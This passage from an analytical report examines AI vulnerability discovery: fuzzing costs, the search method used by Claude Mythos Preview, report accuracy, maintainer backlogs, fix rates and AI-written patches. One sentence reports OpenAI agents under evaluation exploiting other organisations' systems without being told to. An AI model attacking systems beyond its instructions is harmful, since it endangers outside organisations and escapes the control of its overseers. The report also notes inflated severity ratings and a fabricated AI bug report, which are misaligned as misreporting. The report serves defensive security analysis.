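|---|---|
| 1% as many | 0.01 |
| The same number | 0.75 |
| Twice as many | 1.2 |
| 100 times as many | 5 |

Böhme and Falk agree with the last row but put the chance that an attacker with twice the machines finds a critical bug at 15% or less. That looks too low, and seems to be the chance of finding one particular bug rather than at least one of the five. Either way, an attacker with less money than the defender gains almost nothing from running the same fuzzer, and one with much more money gains little for what it spends.

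The result depends on the ratio of the two budgets, so it protects only projects that somebody has already fuzzed heavily. If the photo library's maintainers ran a fuzzer on one laptop for a weekend, an attacker could reach the bottom row with 100 laptops. Böhme and Falk expect most vulnerabilities in an unfuzzed program to take little computing to find. Their rule also assumes both sides use the same fuzzer. A better fuzzer changes every $p_i$, and one researcher who responded to their findings thought improvements could cut the computing needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude.

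### Where the fuzzers didn't look

Attackers can also search code that the defenders' fuzzers don't reach. OSS-Fuzz publishes reports of which code its fuzzers cover, and coverage is very low in many projects that important infrastructure relies on. Harnesses take skill to write and need updating as the code changes. Network protocols are especially hard to fuzz, because the code worth testing may run only after several correct messages in the right order. In the model of 100 bugs, defenders find almost none in these areas, so attackers keep nearly all the bugs they find there.

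A fuzzer can miss bugs even in code it has run, since a line may fail only for one unusual value. Logic errors are even harder to find. If a photo-sharing site shows a private album to a stranger, nothing crashes and there is no bad memory access for a sanitizer to catch. Somebody has to write a separate check for each kind of failure like this. Google added one to OSS-Fuzz in December 2021 for flaws like Log4Shell, but only after that flaw in a popular Java logging library had become public.

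### Does the cost curve hold for AI that reads code?

AI first helped fuzzing by writing harnesses. Google began using it for this in 2023, and by November 2024 AI-written harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects (The Hacker News, 2024). One of these harnesses exposed an OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades. According to Google, no existing human-written harness could have found it.

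AI systems that read the code directly don't need a harness to find a suspicious line. Tan's *VEGA* (2026) describes an AI code auditor that found hundreds of valid Linux kernel bugs between February and July 2026, after syzbot had been fuzzing the kernel for nine years. The kernel's easy-to-find bugs had run out only for fuzzers. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that every new tool exposes another set of bugs, and that this is why fuzzing never exhausted the bugs in OpenSSL. AISLE sells bug-finding, so it has a financial interest in bugs not running out, but the kernel results fit its argument.

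Böhme and Falk's rule may still apply to repeated scans with the same model. Returns could fall faster than they do for fuzzing, because a model may miss the same kinds of bug on every run. A rich attacker would then gain more from a better model than from more runs of the one defenders have already used, and defenders would have to scan again whenever a stronger model came out.

Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that continuously scanning large codebases with the most capable models costs too much for most projects, whereas OSS-Fuzz is free and almost never raises a false alarm. They work for Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz. The cost of scanning favors attackers, because an attacker needs to scan a project only once with a new model, while its defenders have to pay to scan every change they make.

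## What have AI systems found, and in what kinds of code?

Since 2024, AI systems have found thousands of vulnerabilities in real software, many of them in code that fuzzers had tested for years. AI systems search differently from fuzzers, which affects the bugs they find.

### How an AI system searches a project

When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview, their instructions were little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the steps:

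1. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5.
2. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-ranked. This makes them less likely to keep finding the same bug.
3. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. In the photo library, it might suspect that the code trusts the width written inside a damaged image.
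4. It builds a test, runs the program and checks the hypothesis, repeating this as often as necessary.
5. It reports either that it found no bug, or a bug with a proof of concept.
6. Another copy of the model reads the report and decides whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

These systems became practical because they could test their hypotheses. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws just by reading risky code, and got too many false alarms to use the method widely. A system that runs the program can discard its wrong guesses, and for memory errors it can use the same sanitizers as a fuzzer. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the older Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly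 6,000 Firefox files in early 2026. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, all of which described real bugs, though only 22 were vulnerabilities.

A fuzzer tries millions of inputs without analyzing the code's purpose, while an AI system tries a few that it has chosen for a reason. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library, that appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 pieces. Frames in ordinary videos contain only a handful. Coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer toward this flaw, because a frame with 10,000 pieces can run the same lines of code as one with ten. But someone reading the code can notice that a counter can grow past what the table storing its values can hold.

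The AI search costs more per attempt. Carlini and colleagues ran their system about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000. It found several dozen bugs. The worst was 27 years old and let attackers crash machines remotely. The run that found that bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Mozilla built its own AI system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure and still uses both. Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April 2026, roughly 37 came from fuzzing and other methods that didn't use the AI system, and outsiders reported another 41.

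### From Big Sleep to GPT-6 Cyber

Google's Big Sleep agent was reporting zero-days in real code by 2024. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems competed to find and patch flaws in open-source projects. The organisers had planted the flaws, so Lbath and colleagues count the results as a benchmark rather than discoveries. By August 2025, an agent that examined Android apps without human help had reached expert accuracy, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed.

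Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, within seven weeks, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems, which nobody had told them to attack.

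OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of these systems, to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model found 81 new Firefox flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity. It also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same research tools, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). The Firefox result is the better evidence of skill at finding flaws, because the Linux result mainly shows skill at exploiting them.

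Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, can now find real vulnerabilities too. In April 2026, Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent using one such model, Kimi K2.5, had reported. In October, 94.5% of the reports from a system using another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, proved correct on one company's production code.

### How many of the reports are right?

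By May 2026, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. By 2 November, firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities from Claude models and confirmed 94.2%, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

These percentages would be lower if maintainers judged the findings. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported it, or if the bug is real but the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers couldn't normally reach the code. In curl's November scan, 91% of the reports described real bugs, but the maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. Either figure could fairly be called the scan's accuracy. An earlier batch of five curl reports from Mythos Preview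 contained one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

The model also tends to rate its findings as more serious than maintainers do. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had put 91.5% of the findings rated by both Claude and maintainers in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers had put 51.3% there. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and the comparison covers only the small share of findings that both had rated by September. Still, maintainers usually know better than an outside reviewer how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide to the danger.

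### Which kinds of code did the bugs come from?

AI systems have found bugs in projects that had already been tested. Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, making one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, and in ten cases it took full control of a fully patched program. Opus 4.6 never got past the third level. In Firefox, which fuzzers and people had searched for years, Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in one release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

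curl was also heavily tested, yet its recent scans turned up only Low-severity vulnerabilities. Firefox is far larger than curl and has to run code from any website its user visits, so years of searching can still leave much of it poorly covered. It's harder to say how much more AI would find in code that nobody has examined. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings in 680 open-source projects, an average of about seven each. Its dashboard doesn't give the projects' sizes or testing histories, and the number of reports also depends on how quickly people can review them.

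Many of the publicised bugs are old. They include the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, a 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw that The Hacker News (2026) credits to OpenAI's Daybreak security programme, and Firefox bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. OSS-Fuzz's finds were typically much younger because it tests projects continuously and catches many mistakes soon after developers make them, whereas the AI systems were searching existing code for the first time. The age difference therefore doesn't show that AI is better at finding old bugs than new ones. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers add it, so the bugs it finds with AI should be younger.

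Memory errors make up about two-thirds of the published finds, or 65 of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard in November. Another 25 are logic errors, such as missing permission checks or faulty cryptography, and five are something else. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why memory errors dominate. They searched important systems, which are mostly written in languages without memory safety. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, and their team had experience with this kind of bug. The mix therefore reflects where and how they looked, and can't show how common each type is.

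The logic errors are more often serious. On the dashboard's ratings, 18 of the 25 are high or critical, compared with 31 of the 65 memory errors. One of the logic errors was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. A fuzzer would probably have missed it, since accepting a forged certificate doesn't crash the program.

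Nearly all of these finds were made with access to source code. There is less evidence about programs that outsiders can examine only in compiled form or over a network. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber attacked web applications without access to their source code and succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 32% for the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra. Measuring how much hiding the source slows a search would require testing the same applications with and without source access. If hiding it does slow the search, that favours companies that scan their own closed programs, since they have the source and most attackers don't.

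### What do the systems miss?

Lbath and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of reports that prove correct, because nobody can calculate what share of a real program's bugs a system found without a count of them all. A system could score 95% on that measure and still miss most of the bugs.

Firefox provides some indirect evidence that AI searches miss bugs. Seven months after Mythos Preview found 180 high-severity bugs there, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more, even though Mozilla had kept scanning with several models in the meantime. Some may have been in new code, but probably not all of them were. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought.

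Models also succeed less often on harder targets. The security testing company Irregular gives models real software and hardware with no planted flaws and asks them to achieve a specific result, which may require finding a new vulnerability or exploiting a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, called Elite.

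Logic errors are probably harder for these systems to find reliably than memory errors, because finding them requires inferring what the developers intended, and no sanitizer can confirm the inference.

Sometimes an AI system finds nothing because developers have already blocked the type of attack it tries. Human researchers had repeatedly used one type of attack to escape from the restricted process in which Firefox runs websites. Mozilla changed the design to block the whole type instead of fixing each case. It later found in its logs that Mythos Preview had made many similar attempts, all of which failed.

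### What changed in the public vulnerability records?

The company announcements cover only the vulnerabilities that those companies chose to count. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, took a wider view by comparing the announcements with public records. In the first part of their two-part survey, AI agents searched more than 50,000 sources for evidence of what AI systems had done, and two of the researchers reviewed the result. These two scored 16 categories themselves and at first agreed with the agents on only 10. After they wrote clearer rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed on 15.

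The second part uses 304,028 CVE records published between 2018 and October 2026, along with data on fixes and attacks. The records show a sharp change in 2026:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated Critical or High | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different people or groups credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

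The monthly total of CVE records rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, with increases in every class of vulnerability. Two-thirds of the growth came from six organisations that issue records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Changes in how a few organisations count could therefore have a large effect on the total. Mozilla, for example, put 316 internally found bugs from one Firefox release into three CVE records. Issuing a record for each bug would have added more than 300 to the total without any change in Firefox's security.

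The increase in severity began before AI systems were finding many bugs. Among the same issuers, the share of records rated Critical or High rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, then jumped to 57% for July to October 2026. AI may explain why the rise sped up, but records that name an AI finder were no more likely to have a high rating than other records from the same issuers.

Between July and October 2026, severe bugs at least ten years old also turned up at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. Most of that increase came from the overall growth in records, since old bugs' share of the records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date the bug in most Linux kernel records but in only 2 to 3% of the others, so this result applies mainly to the kernel.

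Software makers' CVE records for their own products grew 2.8-fold, while records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew 1.6-fold. Until then, third parties' records had been growing faster since 2022, and the makers' had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Lbath and colleagues take the change as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. This is plausible, because owners can search their whole codebase and fix what they find without having to persuade anyone else. But the data can only show whether owners are finding more than outside researchers, not whether they are finding more than attackers, who don't apply for CVE records.

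It is also hard to say how much of the growth AI caused. Records that name an AI system made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026, and about 4% of the additional 50,000 records. AI's true share is probably much higher, because most records don't name any tool. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, after their share had fallen for three years. That would make sense if AI had let many inexperienced people find vulnerabilities, though it doesn't show that they used it. AI is still the most likely main cause of the changes, given their timing and breadth.

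### How long do restricted abilities stay restricted?

When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it expected other AI companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released one within a few weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute found the generally available GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, as Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted in May. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and let only approved defenders use the model with fewer. Later that month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues predicted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in six to 12 months.

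Open-weight models matter more for attackers, because the models' developers can't monitor users or withdraw access. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the AI Security Institute's tests of how far these models lag behind frontier models. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Opus 4.6 had in February. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, the gap was around seven months. The open models' safeguards did little to prevent misuse. A long test cost about $85 on Opus and $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

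Lbath and colleagues made estimates of their own and cite others from the research group Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Open-weight delay |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | GLM-5.3 and the leading US models | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
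| Epoch AI | Overall security skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on 12 security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented unattended discovery in real software, with most reports correct | About 10 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | The same, with expert accuracy | About 14 months |

The longest delay estimates depend on when somebody published a result. A model may have been capable of the work months earlier, and an attacker who used it would have had no reason to announce it, so Lbath and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits. The shorter estimates can be too low, because a model can match another on a benchmark and still do worse on real software. GLM-5.3 came out four months after partners got Mythos Preview and did almost as well in Anthropic's test of building browser exploits, succeeding in 12% of 410 attempts compared with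 Mythos Preview's 14%. But by early November, no open-weight model had publicly matched Mythos Preview's accuracy in real code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.

A delay of four to eight months is short by the standards of vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days, about four and a half months, between reporting a bug and publishing its details. If the shortest estimate is right, then before that period ends, attackers could download a model comparable to the one that found the bug.

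## Can maintainers fix bugs as fast as AI reports them?

A disclosure deadline of 90 or 135 days is long enough only if the maintainers get to the report before it passes. Whether they do depends on how many reports are already waiting and how long each takes to check.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose the photo library's two maintainers can spare ten hours a week between them for security reports, and each report takes two hours to assess. They can handle five a week. If ten arrive every week, the backlog grows by five a week. After ten weeks 50 reports are waiting, and a new one will sit for another ten weeks before anyone reads it. In general, if $a$ reports arrive each week and the maintainers can assess only $c$, a report that arrives after $t$ weeks has to wait

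$$t\left(\frac{a}{c} - 1\right)$$

weeks. The wait keeps growing for as long as reports arrive faster than people can assess them.

Waits can get long even before that point, because reports arrive in bunches and some take much longer to handle than others. In the standard queueing model for random arrivals, a report leaves the queue an average of $1/(c-a)$ weeks after it arrives. For the photo library, that is half a week when three reports arrive each week, one week when four do, and ten weeks at 4.9. A small increase in reports can therefore cause a project that copes well one month to fall far behind the next.

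Maintainers can limit the damage by handling the most serious reports first. But they have to read a report to find out how serious it is, and Claude's severity ratings were well above the maintainers' ratings.

Stenberg put curl's load in September 2025 at three or four reports a week, each taking hours or days. In October 2026, about ten arrived every day over one weekend and the days that followed, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). This is how many people would have to work full time just to assess them:

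| Work per report | September 2025, 3.5 a week | October 2026, 70 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.2 people | 3.5 people |
| 1 working day | 0.7 people | 14 people |
| 2 working days | 1.4 people | 28 people |

curl's security team had seven members in 2025. If all seven had done nothing else, they could have kept up with the October rate only by spending four hours or less on each report. Several members usually look at the same report, so four hours doesn't go far.

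The team could recover from a single bad week. If they could assess 35 reports a week, a week of 70 would leave a backlog of 35, which they could clear in two weeks if arrivals then fell to half their capacity. But if the October rate continued, after about three months each new report would wait 90 days to be assessed. The long-run rate is somewhere between these two cases. Stenberg wrote on 22 October that hundreds of reports had arrived within the last few months, compared with about 15 a month at the 2025 rate.

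### curl's reports went from mostly false to mostly true

According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 described confirmed vulnerabilities. Some were fabricated, and *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the AI had invented the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash. curl paid a bounty for valid vulnerabilities, so people had a reason to submit whatever a chatbot gave them. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

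Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports have practically disappeared since that spring. It's unclear how much ending the bounty contributed, because the models were improving at the same time. Mozilla noticed a similar change in AI-generated reports over a few months and attributed it to better models and better ways of directing them. Ending the bounty didn't keep the number of reports down for long.

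True reports take more work than false ones. Maintainers can dismiss a report as soon as they see that the function in it doesn't exist, but for a real bug they have to work out whether an attacker could reach it and what damage it could do. Stenberg finds AI systems good at spotting bugs but still weak at making these judgments. AI reports run to hundreds of lines, and people using the same tools often report the same bug. Most reports now include a good proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but few include a fix.

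Stenberg also says that once the team has confirmed a curl bug, the fix is usually quick. Most of the team's work on a report therefore goes into deciding what it means, and a tool that only wrote fixes would save little of that work. The team would also have to review the fixes. AI-assisted code contributions to curl rose so steeply in the autumn that the project now limits each contributor to two open at once.

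People often tell Stenberg to ignore AI reports, but he replies that some describe real vulnerabilities and that ignoring those would leave users exposed. A few maintainers also sell support for curl under contracts that require secure releases. The team has instead decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public.

### Who pays for the checking?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of a useful report into four main parts: generating candidates ($C_G$), validating them ($C_V$), preparing a fix and its tests ($C_R$), and the maintainers' own triage, review and release work ($C_T$). If a tool produces $N$ candidates and a fraction $\pi$ are real vulnerabilities, each one that maintainers accept costs

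$$\frac{C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T}{N\pi}$$

AI has cut $C_G$ the most. In an example Stenberg cites from the security company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. If one in ten were real, each real vulnerability would cost about $360 to find and check, including less than a dollar for the scan. Doubling the share of findings that are real would halve the cost per vulnerability.

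A company that scans its own program pays for both the scan and the checking, so it has a reason to filter the findings well. When an outsider scans an open-source project, the outsider pays the $315 and can leave the maintainers with 1,780 hours of checking. Pesoli and colleagues point out that the maintainers' time and funding don't grow automatically with the number of reports.

### Which reports get fixed?

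Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports from different programmes ended in a fix:

| Who sent the reports | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-backed programme | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
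| XBOW, an AI system, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The first three programmes sent small numbers of selected reports, and the others sent reports in bulk. That fits the backlog explanation, but Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports.

The gap between Anthropic's two rows is the most informative, because the same company's models found both sets of bugs. Outside review probably helps, since maintainers can trust a checked report sooner. But the reviewing firms also prioritise the most severe findings, which maintainers have more reason to fix, and the direct reports may include false positives, which need no fix. The project also matters. curl had asked for its November scan, and its maintainers dealt with most of those reports within two weeks.

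Many of the unfixed reports are new, but that can't explain most of the gap with Big Sleep. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched 97 of them (6%). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629 (12%). Even if all 629 patches were for bugs reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those older reports after more than five months. The true share is probably lower.

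Between those two dates, Anthropic's total grew by about 149 reports a week, and the number of patches grew by about 23. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 bugs still open in November, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

Some of these open reports need no fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a bug as patched only if the patch came after the report, and VulnCheck found several cases where the patch seemed to have come before the report. Anthropic also may not hear about every fix. It lowered its November totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates, so the weekly figures are rough.

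There is a second backlog, of confirmed bugs that maintainers haven't been told about. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would decline to fix. Still, Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity. It also tries to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, and some have asked it to slow down. Slower reporting keeps their workload manageable, but users stay exposed to any attacker who finds the same bugs in the meantime.

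Patch the Planet's 24% is harder to explain, because Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs it with OpenAI, gives each selected project a week of an engineer's time and writes patches as well as reports. Undated figures from OpenAI for its open-source work may help explain it. Reviewers had identified 858 issues in 41 projects but produced only 263 patches, so most issues had no patch for maintainers to accept. Maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches, or more than half.

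### Scanning your own code

Mozilla maintains Firefox, so it could fix the bugs without persuading anyone else to do it. It shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, between 60 and 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code, or about four fixes each, and others triaged bugs, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says the work involved long days for months.

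The model was only one part of the system. Each copy of it worked on a single file, as in Anthropic's searches. The system then compared each result with known bugs and fed it into the same tracking, triage and release process as any other security bug. Its developers worked closely with the engineers who received the reports, so they could quickly correct whatever was wasting the engineers' time. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse the bug-hunting part, but would have to build the rest around their own code and procedures.

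Mozilla also saves time by not proving that each bug is exploitable. If a sanitizer reports a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could use it, rates it high severity and fixes it. An outside reporter usually has to make a stronger case to get a busy maintainer's attention.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint by more than 250 people to find and fix vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, across over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company's AI agents identified 37% of all findings as duplicates, and the team stopped sending findings to engineers until it had improved its filter for duplicates.

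Few open-source projects could copy this. libxml2, a library that many other programs use to read XML files, depended on one unpaid maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, who said in June 2025 that he was spending several hours a week on security reports. He stopped keeping the reports secret and began treating them like other bugs. Later that year, FFmpeg's developers complained publicly about a Big Sleep report on a flaw in code for an old video game's files, and argued that wealthy companies should send patches or money with their reports. They fixed the flaw anyway, so a project can have a high fix rate that doesn't show how much of the work was unpaid.

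The Linux kernel has far more developers, many of them employed by companies, but Stenberg lists it among the overloaded projects, along with git, Django, Python and Wireshark. Kernel maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with AI as public, which should leave the kernel's security team with fewer reports to handle in secret. Smaller projects are getting more reports too. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale".

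### Has patch latency changed?

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the software's makers, gives those makers 120 days to fix each one. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median rose to 148 days in the latest six weeks, but that period included only 28 fixed cases, so it's too early to call this a slowdown.

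Chrome's developers fix bugs much faster. They fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have had better proofs of concept or described more serious bugs, but we can't tell which from the medians.

These figures are reassuring about companies with paid security staff, but they don't show that everyone is keeping up. The Zero Day Initiative's medians are just under its deadline, which suggests that makers often schedule their work around it and could have fixed many bugs sooner. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample provides little evidence of how makers handle AI reports. The medians also exclude unfixed bugs, so a project that fixes the bugs in five of its 100 reports within a week and never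 opens the other 95 has a median time to fix of under a week.

### Can AI write the fixes?

The password-manager company 1Password tested AI-written patches for six serious vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, says in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team chose vulnerabilities that were less than about two months old and needed changes in several parts of the code. Because the vulnerabilities were so recent, the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training.

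The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches, and removed 400 attempts in which a model had gone looking for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and broke nothing.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
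- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. Giving the models carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes only slightly, to 31%, and giving them wrong guidance lowered it to 15%.

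Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, so a clean patch cost roughly $10. But an expert who understands the code has to work out which one in four patches is clean.

AI agents wrote all of the fixes in OpenAI's sprint, and engineers later rolled back only 0.53% of them. Lbath and colleagues count this as expert-level patching, which seems generous, because people roll back a fix when it causes visible trouble, and a patch that leaves part of a vulnerability unfixed usually doesn't. Incomplete patches were by far the most common failure in 1Password's test, where 49.3% of patches left at least one way to attack the program, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. OpenAI does retest fixes after deployment, but its rollback rate doesn't show how many passed.

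The two organisations also measured different stages, as 1Password judged everything the models produced, while OpenAI counted fixes after human review and tests on running services. Both numbers could be right if the reviewers and tests threw out most of the bad patches. OpenAI's agents also worked on the company's own systems, and its engineers were available to explain what the code was meant to do.

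1Password's test was deliberately hard, and 1Password acknowledges that default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. On PatchEval, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84%. Some of the difference from 1Password's results probably comes from easier bugs and from fixes the models had already seen. Maintainers have also accepted AI patches in real projects, including every kernel backport submitted from the PortGPT system. Backports are easier because a correct fix already exists for a newer version.

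AI can therefore save maintainers time on simple fixes and on code with good tests, as long as somebody checks the result. For a difficult flaw in a project with few tests, reviewing four patches to find the one correct one could take longer than writing a fix by hand.

### Paying for people to check

Most of the new money for open-source security comes from companies that make or host AI tools. OpenAI has committed $17 million in direct support and credits for its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and AWS have also pledged money to two Linux Foundation security programmes, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding for its Secure Open Source Fund. Plushcap reports that the fund has supported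 188 projects and its 12-month programme pays $10,000 per project.

At the hourly rate in Contrast Security's example, $10,000 pays for about 139 hours, or 278 reports at half an hour each. curl would receive that many in four weeks at its October rate. Credits can pay for an AI system to sort reports or draft fixes, but they don't pay a maintainer to make the final decision. Even cash helps only if maintainers can take time away from their other jobs or find someone else who knows the code.

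GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the work before sending bug reports to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes their pilot, Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining bug by hand and worked out a fix, spending an average of about two days on each project. The maintainers of ImageMagick, an image-processing program included in the pilot, had typically needed 30 to 60 minutes to understand a report before they could start fixing the bug.

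By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, though only 14 of those fixes had reached users in a release. The share fixed was more than twice that for Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports. The comparison somewhat favors the pilot, because all six projects already had support from GitHub's fund and received far fewer reports. Two days of checking per project is still worthwhile if it makes maintainers this much more likely to fix what they receive.

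## How dangerous is the wait between a public fix and its release?

About three-quarters of the fixes from GitHub and Microsoft's pilot were still waiting for a release in mid-November. Most open-source projects write their code in public, so attackers can often read a finished fix before users can install it. This delay used to do limited harm, because turning a fix into an exploit usually took an expert days or weeks. Two experiments in 2026 found that AI models can do it in hours, and one experiment used a model that anyone can download.

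### Why a fix shows where the flaw was

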